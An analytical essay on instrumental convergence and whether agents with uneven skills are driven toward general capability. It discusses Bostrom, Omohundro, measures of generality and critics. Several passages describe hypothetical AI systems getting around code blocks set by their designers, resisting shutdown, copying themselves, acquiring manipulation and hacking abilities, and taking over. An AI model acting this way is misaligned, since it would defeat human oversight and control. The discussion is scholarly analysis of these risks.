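# Instrumental pressure toward general capability, whatever an agent's final goal

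## Capability profiles, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

Instrumental pressure toward general capability is a hypothesised tendency of goal-directed agents to acquire skills they lack, because those skills would help them reach their goals. An engineer who wants to build a bridge but can't persuade the town council to pay for it has a reason to learn persuasion, even if she has no interest in it for its own sake. If nearly every goal gives an agent reasons like this, agents that start out strong in some areas and weak in others should tend to become competent in most of them. The discussion starts from two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis.

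### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is, though Bostrom qualifies both the goals and the levels of intelligence with "more or less". In one of his examples, a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could have any level of intelligence.

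The orthogonality thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a search for good plans can serve any goal. His definition doesn't include the ability to recognize what is worth wanting. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still predict and plan flawlessly, which is all the thesis requires.

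Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and minds that modify themselves raise a further difficulty. He also claims only that the combinations are possible, not that engineers could easily build a chosen one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) interprets Bostrom's repeated "more or less" as marking a typical expectation with room for exceptions, and distinguishes a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. The strong version holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, and the weak version that each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples count only against the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute because its defender needs only one suitable environment for each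 pairing.

Bostrom adds in parentheses, without developing the point, that an agent could be extremely intelligent, even superintelligent, "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". The graph's intelligence axis can't represent this well, because it gives each agent one number, and it takes at least two to describe an agent that is brilliant at engineering and obtuse about people.

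### From one score to a profile

A capability profile records how well an agent performs in each of several domains. A hypothetical agent might score 0.9 in planning, 0.8 in coding and 0.2 in persuasion, on a scale from 0 (no ability) to 1 (full mastery). Researchers call a profile with such large differences between domains jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the pattern as "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

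Recent work on measuring AI also uses capability profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and proposes reporting a system's strengths and weaknesses as a "cognitive profile". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten domains, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence and weighted equally. It reports an uneven profile for the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5.

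The single axis seems natural largely because of what psychologists have found in people. Charles Spearman observed in the early twentieth century that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and he inferred a common factor, *g*. But *g* describes how scores vary across a population. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that we cannot infer an individual's generality from *g*, and that a population with a strong common factor may still contain a few extreme specialists. For artificial agents, it is also unclear what the population would be.

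Domains also overlap, to varying degrees, in the cognitive work they demand. The LessWrong wiki entry *general intelligence* imagines an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The two tasks demand almost the same cognitive work, so a designer would have to add something special to keep the abilities apart. Tic-tac-toe and recognising pictures of cats have far less in common. Most of the interesting cases lie in between. The entry lists, among other serious proposals, the view that an AI could at a given moment be a superhumanly good engineer and rather bad at modelling human psychology. If persuasion draws on much the same work as planning, a little exposure to people might quickly raise the invented agent's 0.2; otherwise the gap could last.

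### More capable and more general

Two quite different changes to the invented agent could both look like improvements. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, provides a way to tell them apart. He takes the generalised mean of the scores, which is found by raising each score to a power *p*, averaging the results, and taking the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, in which a strength fully offsets a weakness. As *p* falls, weaknesses count for more. The formula becomes the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the weakest score as *p* falls without limit.

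| Planning / coding / persuasion | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| Sharpened: 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| Broadened: 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Levelled: 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Sharpening and broadening each add 0.3 points in total, raising the average to 0.73. Sharpening leaves the agent's gap unchanged, while broadening closes part of it and raises the harmonic mean from 0.41 to 0.69. The levelled agent becomes more even but loses a little average capability.

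Evenness alone doesn't make an agent general, since one that scores 0.2 in every domain is perfectly even and nearly useless. Fourati requires "coherent sufficiency", which is consistently high competence with no domain so weak that it holds back the rest. Here, a general profile means competence in nearly all the domains that matter and no disabling gap. Choosing *p* also requires an assumption about how skills combine, which can't be derived from the arithmetic. An agent whose goal never involves other people may lose nothing by scoring 0.2 in persuasion, and in that case even the harmonic mean overstates the effect of the low score.

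### Generality as the measurable property

Evenness is also a flawed measure of generality because it depends on how the tester groups the tasks, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show. They compare two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The variance of the scores is 0.016 for the first agent and 0.203 for the second, so the first looks more general. But each task consists of four pass-or-fail items, and sorting the items by difficulty makes the second agent look more general. It solves the easy items reliably and fails as they get harder, while the first fails items at every level of difficulty, including every item from one subject area.

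On their account, an agent is fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Its capability is the area under that curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*)d*h*. The spread of its successes is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫*h*ψ(*h*)d*h* grows as successes move toward harder tasks. Generality is 1/S. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond has Ψ = 10, M = 50 and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 20 has the same capability of 10, but M = 100, a spread of 10 and a generality of 0.1.

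Capability and generality also varied separately in some of the team's data. Among 496 people who attempted a set of visual mazes, the correlation between capability and a normalised version of generality was 0.03. On a test of letter sequences, two programs that search for arithmetic progressions performed very well overall but were less general than most of the human participants, because they solved some hard sequences and missed simple ones that followed a different pattern. The correlation reached 0.92 in a comparison of object recognition in humans, macaques and neural networks, but the team suspects that the experimental design produced much of the effect.

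Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and propose dropping intelligence from evaluation altogether. They argue that researchers have never agreed on what the word means, and that language models that lead on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often presented as an intelligence test, do not necessarily lead when people vote for the answers they prefer. They separate three assumptions that are usually made together: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right test, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains the results. In their illustration, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence",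 which in the story no single set of numbers can capture. They keep only the first assumption, which an evaluator can test without a theory of what explains the results.

Dhar and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence is real by arguing that overlap between tasks can explain correlated scores without it. That is a fair argument for a simpler explanation, but the robot story assumes that a common factor fails, so it cannot count as evidence that it does. Their first formal definition of generality is expected performance over a range of tasks. This average would rate the sharpened and broadened agents equally if the three skills carried equal weight. They then say that a mean cannot distinguish agents with different patterns of failure, and adopt a measure of spread modelled on that of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. Generality can therefore be measured once someone has specified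 the tasks and their difficulty. It can also come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with five levels, ordered by how many kinds of task an agent has mastered.

All these measures can describe either what an agent does now or what it could learn to do. The wiki entry *general intelligence* defines the term as the capacity to learn a very wide variety of domains, and contrasts this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo plans only among legal Go moves and cannot learn anything else. Two agents with the invented profile might therefore have very different prospects if one can learn to persuade and the other cannot improve its persuasion score of 0.2.

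### Instrumental convergence and the three ways to close a gap

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, gives a reason to expect capability profiles to change. The thesis is that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goal might still predict some of its means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Of these, cognitive enhancement bears on capability profiles, since it covers any improvement in an agent's own reasoning, knowledge or skills. Bostrom expects agents to pursue it because better decisions make success more likely.

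Suppose the invented agent needs a permit from a city council. It could study and practice persuasion until its own score reached 0.6. It could use its strength in coding to build a negotiating program or train a successor that has the skill. Or it could get the skill from others by hiring a lobbyist. Bostrom's paper has material on each route, including software agents that download skills, agents that value better algorithms and engineering, and agents with access to reliable expert advice, which "may have little need" for knowledge of their own. These routes overlap, since a downloaded skill comes from elsewhere but becomes the agent's own.

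Learning changes the agent's profile. If the agent uses a tool or hires a lobbyist instead, its persuasion score stays at 0.2, but the council may still grant the permit. A successor has its own profile, which may be general even if the agent that built it never becomes general. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities directly because a system might likewise complete a broader task by compensating for an ability it lacks.

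A jagged capability profile can also even out for causes unrelated to the agent's reasons. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a finite budget of updates that goes more to some capabilities than others. On that model, developers could fill a gap by redirecting the budget. The hypothesis of instrumental pressure requires that the agent itself, given its goal and present abilities, stand to gain from acquiring the capabilities it lacks. For its own profile to change, learning them must also serve it better than building or hiring something else to do the work. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals can accompany which abilities, not what the agent does next, so it leaves open whether an agent's own reasons move its profile toward generality, whatever its goal.

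## The case that almost any goal favours general capability

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking AI systems of any design will have their own reasons to improve, and so will tend to study how they work and then make themselves better. He used the word "drives" for tendencies like these, which will appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

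In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro explained the reasoning with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Most of the robot's actions affect a single game, but a change to its own software, such as a more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning, could improve every game it will ever play. Omohundro thought that designers would struggle to prevent such changes. If they blocked the robot's access to its code, it would treat the block as another problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a separate program to do the work instead. Self-modification is also risky for the robot, because a mistake that altered its goals would last. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects less self-improvement than most accounts assume.

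Bostrom builds on Omohundro's work but finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to. "Pressure" here likewise means only that the agent has a reason to act. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares Bostrom's convergent goals with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "good trick" in evolution. Eyesight is useful in so many environments that it evolved repeatedly in separate lineages. Agents with different final goals might similarly each develop better reasoning.

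The argument still has prominent defenders. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same pattern of reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that a superintelligent machine would have a use for more resources and power under almost any goal. Applied to an agent with an uneven profile, the strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses whatever it expects will best achieve it.
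2. For almost any final goal, the agent would do better with some skills that it now lacks.
3. The agent can recognise this, and it has some way of acquiring those skills.
4. Those skills are worth more to the agent than they cost, and they repay its effort better than further work on its strengths would.

If nearly all capable agents meet these conditions, nearly all will move toward a general profile. Omohundro's talk and Bostrom's paper focus on the benefits of improvement. Neither compares the gain from repairing a weakness with the gain from extending a strength, though a prediction of generality depends on that comparison.

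### Why a free skill cannot lower expected success

The claim that new skills help under almost any goal has a simple mathematical core. Let *K* be the agent's present skills and A(*K*) the set of plans it can carry out with them. Let U measure how far a plan achieves the final goal. The agent's expected success is that of its best available plan:

V(*K*) = max E[U(*a*)], taken over all plans *a* in A(*K*).

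If the agent gains an extra skill *s* without giving anything up, it can still carry out every plan it had before, because it can leave the new skill unused. Its new set of plans contains the old set, so its best plan is at least as good as before, and V(*K* + *s*) ≥ V(*K*).

Suppose the agent wants a permit from the city council, and a written application has a 40% chance of success. The agent then learns to argue its case in person. If a hearing would succeed 60% of the time, the agent asks for one and raises its chance by 20 percentage points. If a hearing would succeed only 30% of the time, the agent sends the written application and its chance stays at 40%.

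The result applies across goals because the derivation puts no condition on what U measures. For example, an agent that counts grains of sand and one that builds bridges can both ignore a useless skill.

Bostrom cites a parallel result about information. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much having it raises the expected value of an agent's best decision. This value is never negative, because the agent can always decide as if it did not have the information. It is zero when the information would never change any decision.

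Both results rest on idealisations. For skills, the derivation assumes that:

- the agent pays nothing to acquire, store or run the new skill;
- learning it does not damage the skills the agent already has;
- the agent can find the best plan in the larger set, and does not abandon a sound written application because it overrates its new eloquence;
- the agent's final goal stays the same, and is not itself a goal about having or lacking the skill;
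- other agents do not react to the skill.

Bostrom warns that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice. For information, he mentions the assumptions that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that agents are not transparent to one another. If others can see what an agent is able to do, a skill can harm the agent even when it goes unused. For example, a council that knows an applicant is an expert manipulator may refuse to meet it, even if the applicant intends to be honest.

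The inequality is also weak, because it rules out a loss without guaranteeing a gain. It would still hold if an agent acquired a thousand new skills that made no difference to anything it did.

### The net value of a skill

Real skills cost time, computing power, money or attention. If we measure that cost in the same units as success, the net value of a skill is

N(*s*) = V(*K* + *s*) − V(*K*) − *c*(*s*).

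Suppose the permit is worth 100 points to the agent. Raising its chance of getting the permit from 40% to 60% is then worth 20 points. If the delay from learning to argue in person loses the agent 5 points, the skill has a net value of 15. If the delay loses it 25 points, the net value is −5 and the agent should stay as it is. A useless skill has a negative net value if learning it loses the agent any points at all. The result about free skills holds for every goal, but it can't show that an agent with any particular goal will learn something. That depends on how the gains compare with the losses, and Bostrom accepts that this varies with the agent's goal and situation.

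Omohundro's point about permanence gives a reason to expect large gains, because an agent acquires a skill once and may use it many times. Suppose the chess robot could redesign its learning algorithm to win one more game in every hundred, but would have to forfeit 50 games it would otherwise have won. If it has 10,000 games left to play, it gains 100 wins and loses 50. If it has only 1,000 left, it gains 10 and should leave the algorithm alone. Pressure to improve therefore grows with the length of time over which the agent cares about results.

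Bostrom describes a special case in which a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. The agent's goal is open-ended, so it can always achieve more of it, and the agent is in a position to become the first superintelligence. If it succeeds, it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and be able to shape the future, including the use of resources in space, as it prefers.

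Suppose an agent wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and expects to reach a million if it stays as it is. It could instead spend half its resources on improving itself, which would mean giving up 500,000 digits for a 1% chance of becoming able to calculate a trillion. That chance is worth ten billion digits in expectation. Even a one-in-a-million chance would be worth a million digits, twice what the agent gave up.

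The calculation assumes that the trillionth digit matters to the agent as much as the first, and that a great gain in intelligence brings a great gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the second assumption in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity over other apes. Davis answers that the much larger increase that came before humans brought no such power. A superintelligence might then have only as much power over us as an elephant has over a mouse, which is far less than a person has. If Davis is right, the agent's gain from greater intelligence is smaller or less likely, but with an open-ended goal, the expected gain would have to shrink by a very large factor to change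 the agent's decision.

The case is narrowed further by requiring the agent to be first, since few agents ever will be. Rivals may already have taken most of what a late starter could have won. Bostrom therefore limits his strongest claim, saying that enhancement would have very high value "at least in this special case". For all other agents, his paper supports only the ordinary weighing of the benefits of enhancement against its drawbacks.

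### When the weakest skill is worth the most

A positive net value gives an agent a reason to become more capable. The formula applies equally to learning a new skill and to improving an old one, so it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to spread its abilities more evenly across domains. For example, when Omohundro's chess robot learns faster "within its domain", it gets better at chess and its abilities become more uneven.

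Omohundro also expects the chess robot to resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since each of these would let it play more chess. Skill at chess would not help it do any of this. It would have to understand computer security, and probably people too. The best general reason to expect broad capability is that agents with very different goals all have to stay in operation, obtain what they need and deal with others, and these tasks require different abilities.

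How strongly this favours the weakest skill depends on how skills combine. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which scores 0.9 in planning, 0.8 in coding and 0.2 in persuasion, can add 0.1 to one score. The table compares three simple rules for calculating success from the scores.

| How success depends on the skills | Now | +0.1 persuasion | +0.1 coding | +0.1 planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
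| Product of all three | 0.144 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| Average of all three | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Best skill only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The product rule fits a project that fails if any stage fails. To build the bridge, the agent must plan it, write the software that controls its construction and persuade the council to allow it. If the scores are independent chances of success at each stage, the project succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144. Adding 0.1 to persuasion raises this by 0.072, while adding 0.1 to planning raises it by 0.016, so the improvement in persuasion should be worth four and a half times as much to the agent.

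Under the average rule, the agent has no reason to prefer one improvement to another. That rule might suit an agent that does three equally important jobs, where success at one doesn't affect the others. If only the best skill counts, as when an agent can choose which single event to enter in a contest, the improvement in persuasion doesn't help.

The pull toward generality requires skills to be complementary, meaning that weakness in one lowers the value of the others. If success is the product *P* of the skill scores, adding a point to one skill raises success by *P* divided by that skill's score, so a point added to the lowest score raises success most. If every point takes the same effort to gain, the agent should improve persuasion, its weakest skill, until it matches coding, then raise the two together until they match planning.

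The effort needed to improve each skill can weaken or cancel this effect. Suppose each unit of effort improves a skill by a tenth of its current level, lifting persuasion from 0.2 to 0.22 or coding from 0.8 to 0.88. Either change raises the product by a tenth, to 0.158, so the preference for the weak skill disappears. Complementary skills favour an even profile only when the weak skill is easy enough to improve. This is often the case, because a beginner learns the basics quickly while an expert works hard for small gains, but not if the agent's design makes the weak domain unusually hard for it.

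The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, workers carry out the separate tasks that go into a product, and one bad mistake can destroy most of its value. A skilled worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are also skilled, so each firm tends to employ workers of similar skill. Similarly, when a single agent is strong in one skill, improving the others becomes more valuable. If the agent's planning score were 0.45 instead of 0.9, adding 0.1 to persuasion would raise its chance of success by 0.036, half as much as before. But the skills in Kremer's model belong to different people, and a firm corrects a weakness by hiring. The model therefore explains why somebody has to be good at persuasion, but not whether the agent should learn it.

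The three-skill example illustrates the argument but isn't evidence about how real goals work. Most real projects mix the rules. The bridge needs both a design and a permit, so the chances of getting each are multiplied, but there may be several ways to get the permit, and only the best of those counts. Multiplication can also discourage improvement. If an agent scores zero in two necessary skills, learning just one leaves its chance of success at zero, so it has a reason to learn either only if it plans to learn both.

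A similar problem arises when only the best skill counts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI with one component that uses specialised techniques and another that reasons in general terms. While the general component gives worse answers than the specialised one, improving it doesn't change the system's output. Once it overtakes the specialised component, each further improvement carries over fully to the output. An agent that judged each small step by its immediate effect would stop before reaching that point, though one that looked far enough ahead might persist. For the three-skill agent, raising persuasion from 0.2 to 0.3 has no effect under this rule, but raising it to 1.0 would increase success from 0.9 to 1.0. Adding 0.1 to planning would do the same, so the agent would still need an unusual reason to improve persuasion instead.

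Bostrom also gives some reason to think that demanding goals make skills complementary. He imagines an engineering AI that is superb at inventing molecular machines but has no other talent. He points out that it might not manage even that on its own, because it would have to interpret what its users asked for, predict how a design would behave in the world, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials. This description of engineering is plausible, but it is not empirical evidence, and a system would need fewer of these skills if people gave it clear instructions and materials.

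### Indirect reach and the cognitive superpowers

An agent might have good reason to gain an ability it lacks but no means of doing so. Bostrom distinguishes an agent's direct reach, which is what it can do with its present abilities, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do after developing abilities it lacks. *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's posts, summarises how he applies this distinction to three forms of superintelligence: a mind that works much faster than ours, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind of higher quality that can solve problems we cannot. They would be good at different things, so their direct reach differs. Since each could eventually build the others, their indirect reach is the same.

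The claim that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach is modest, because Bostrom says humans have the same reach, assuming we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. He adds that any of the three forms could create the others much sooner than we could create any of them. An ability within an agent's indirect reach may therefore still be centuries away.

The idea also explains why Bostrom doesn't expect an early imbalance in an AI's abilities to last. He grants that a "seed AI", an early system able to improve itself, might at first be good at mathematics and programming but poor at dealing with people, because improving AI probably takes similar skills to the first two. He thinks it a mistake to expect the same imbalance in the mature system, because a system good enough at improving minds could build whatever abilities it lacks, including empathy and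 political judgement.

Bostrom names six abilities that would matter to an AI seeking power, and calls them cognitive superpowers:

- intelligence amplification, which is skill at improving AI systems, including itself;
- strategizing, or planning to reach distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation;
- hacking;
- technology research;
- economic productivity.

In *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom claims that a system with the intelligence amplification superpower could use it to acquire all the other superpowers on his list. He gives strategizing a similar but less direct role, since a system that plans well enough could arrange for human programmers and researchers to concentrate on improving it.

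It is harder to settle which abilities an agent must start with. At a minimum, it must notice that a gap in its abilities is making it less successful, have some way to change itself or get others to change it, and be able to keep going until the change helps. AlphaGo has none of these abilities, although it plays Go better than any person. The three-skill agent looks more promising, since planning and coding are close to the abilities Bostrom has in mind. But an agent can code competently and still be far from able to do research that improves minds, and one that scores 0.2 in persuasion may be a poor judge of why the council keeps refusing it. Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, which is why he concentrates on superintelligent ones. An agent with uneven abilities may be least able to see its reasons for improvement in the domain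 where it most needs to improve.

An AI might also start with a narrow skill at gaining money or influence. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, a reader imagines an AI that can only trade shares, but does it well enough to collect trillions. Its wealth could pay for research into more general AI. Another reader replies that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader become so dominant. A narrow strength can fail in this way when other agents respond to it, and the trader would lack the social and strategic skills to anticipate their response.

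Opposition makes a large difference in Bostrom's account too. He defines a threshold of capability above which an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe, provided that it is patient, careful about catastrophic risks and free of opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he thinks the threshold is low enough that present human intelligence would pass it, as would some agents that are strong in only a few narrow areas. An agent with plenty of time and no rivals can build its other abilities gradually, but one with rivals needs some of them at the outset, when it is least likely to have them.

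### Does skill at improving AI bring the other skills?

Bostrom's account relies most heavily on intelligence amplification, and a forum post, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), criticises that part of it. The post claims that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning.

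According to the post, the argument for rapid self-improvement switches between the first two senses of general intelligence. A machine that can do everything people can do will be able to build AI, because people can. But Bostrom must treat intelligence as a single quantity that contributes to its own growth to conclude that the machine will then become ever more intelligent. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate abilities, there may be no such quantity, and the machine would have to improve each ability in its own way and keep them in the right balance. A machine with a high general intelligence score might pass IQ tests but be useless at building better AI.

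The author makes a similar complaint about the superpowers. Skill at planning may help with scientific research, language and social manipulation, but each also requires much more. The author thinks a machine with planning skill alone is highly unlikely to acquire all six superpowers, but a machine with all human cognitive abilities is highly likely to.

Those two judgements create a difficulty for any claim about uneven agents, because a machine that already has nearly every human ability needs no pressure to become general, and one that has only one or two may lack the means to. The instrumental argument therefore matters for agents in between, which are capable enough to extend their abilities but still have serious gaps. Neither Bostrom nor the post says how large that group is.

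A commenter on the post replies that there doesn't need to be a single quantity, since an AI could make progress on several abilities at once. The commenter also suggests that a few underlying factors might account for most human reasoning, so improving them would help in many fields. The post's author answers that human intelligence and the history of AI research both look like collections of special-purpose functions, and that Bostrom should provide some evidence that these few factors exist.

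The commenter's first reply is enough to show that an agent can have a reason to fill each gap separately, even if no common factor connects them and its progress never accelerates. The objection therefore weakens forecasts of a sudden rise in intelligence more than it weakens the claim that agents have reasons to broaden their abilities. But if skill at improving AI doesn't carry over from one domain to another, the agent must close each gap almost from scratch, and some gaps will not be worth the effort.

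Evidence from humans supports the objection up to a point, including an example from Bostrom's own book. He describes people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but function normally in most other respects, and concludes that some talents require specialised neural circuitry as well as general processing power. General ability evidently doesn't repair such a deficit by itself. Bostrom answers that software is easier to edit than a brain, so an AI could add the component it lacked. This removes one obstacle, since nobody can install new circuitry in a person with amusia, but the AI would still have to work out what the missing component should be.

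How far the process goes depends partly on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its gains in ability to improve itself again. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies this as the key issue in debates about self-improvement. Suppose an agent with uneven abilities has four gaps, each worth 10 points to close, and closing the first uses resources worth 8 points. If each gap it closes reduces the resources needed for the next by a quarter, the four gaps take 8, 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 points, and the agent closes them all. If each gap it closes instead increases the resources needed for the next by half, the second would take 12 points, which is more than closing it is worth. The agent then stops after the first gap and remains uneven, although its goal and its reasons to improve are the same in both cases.

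Research often gets harder as it progresses. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* recalls that the early experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories to do, and that each later one was far harder. Bostrom expects the difficulty to vary, as it does in a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is slow, and the last pieces go in quickly. *Superintelligence 8* suggests further research on whether competing self-modifying agents would converge on a stable form of general intelligence. It also raises the question of whether an agent could be good at predicting economies and bad at predicting astronomical events. If both kinds of prediction rely mostly on the same mechanisms, an agent that has mastered one could learn the other with little extra effort, and that effort might be worthwhile even if the agent's goal gave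 it little use for astronomy.

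## The case that useful skills depend on the goal

A skill can be useful to an agent and still not justify the effort of acquiring it. Bostrom himself sees no general reason for agents to seek improvements they can't use. Several philosophers have since argued that whether an improvement is worth pursuing depends on the agent's goal and situation far more than his convergence thesis suggests.

### Improvements an agent can do without

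One of Bostrom's examples concerns consistency. Suppose an agent believes there is a 60% chance that the council will grant a permit and a 60% chance that it will refuse. The agent would pay 60 points for a ticket worth 100 if the permit is granted, and 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it is refused. A bookmaker could sell it both tickets, collect 120 points and pay out only 100. But as Bostrom points out, an agent that never bets, or never meets such a bookmaker, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting its beliefs.

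An agent may also gain by giving up an ability it already has. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Once it stops moving, it has less use for complex information processing, which takes a lot of energy to maintain.

Some goals directly favour ignorance, such as a reader's wish to be surprised by the ending of a detective novel. At the extreme, Bostrom says, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, cares too little about the distant future to invest in it, or has a final goal that forbids it. A world government that wasn't sure of staying united might avoid technologies that would help rebels. The same reasons apply to skills, so such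 a government might not want its own departments to become expert at deception.

These exceptions do not refute the convergence thesis, which covers a wide range of goals and situations but not all of them. It is harder to determine how common the exceptions are.

### From having a skill to pursuing it

In a draft of *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent could improve its own mind first, but that would delay the milk. Self-improvement would therefore have negative net value, even if it made the agent better at nearly everything.

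Gallow thinks the convergence thesis wrongly combines the claim that something would be valuable to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An agent never lowers its expected success by gaining a skill if it gives up nothing to get it, but this result supports only the first claim. Gallow thinks results like this are too easy to be interesting. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena also can't hurt an agent that gives up nothing to get them, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will pursue them.

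Some people reply to Gallow that a superintelligence could improve itself at very little cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires. This is a good answer if the agent might dislike change for its own sake, but it is weaker when the cost is delay. If learning a skill takes a second instead of a year, it becomes worthwhile for many goals that a year's delay would have damaged, though perhaps not for every goal.

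Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names the two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. He argues that the second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent usually has several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that wants to build a bridge might see that learning to manipulate people would get it the permit, but choose not to learn because it values honesty.

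A defender of the convergence thesis could include honesty in the agent's final goal and then work out what serves that goal overall. This preserves the formal argument, but it makes the usefulness of manipulation depend on what else the agent wants, which is Thorstad's point.

Thorstad is mainly concerned with a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that most people want some money but very few want to rule the world. Predicting that agents will become generally capable also requires a claim about degree. Agents with uneven abilities would have to keep learning until they had no disabling gaps left, rather than stop after a few missing skills.

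Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it "promotes" one of its goals. Usually this means that the action makes success more likely, but that leaves open what the action is being compared with. In Sharadin's example, a job applicant called Artie will get the job if he writes to either the department chair or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair therefore guarantees him the job, but makes him no more likely to get it than if he didn't write to the chair.

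Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if Pr(G | A) > Pr(G | B). This makes the convergence thesis harder to defend. Almost any agent has a reason to seek extreme wealth rather than none, but that matters only if it has no other choices. Many goals give no reason to seek extreme wealth rather than a moderate amount. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

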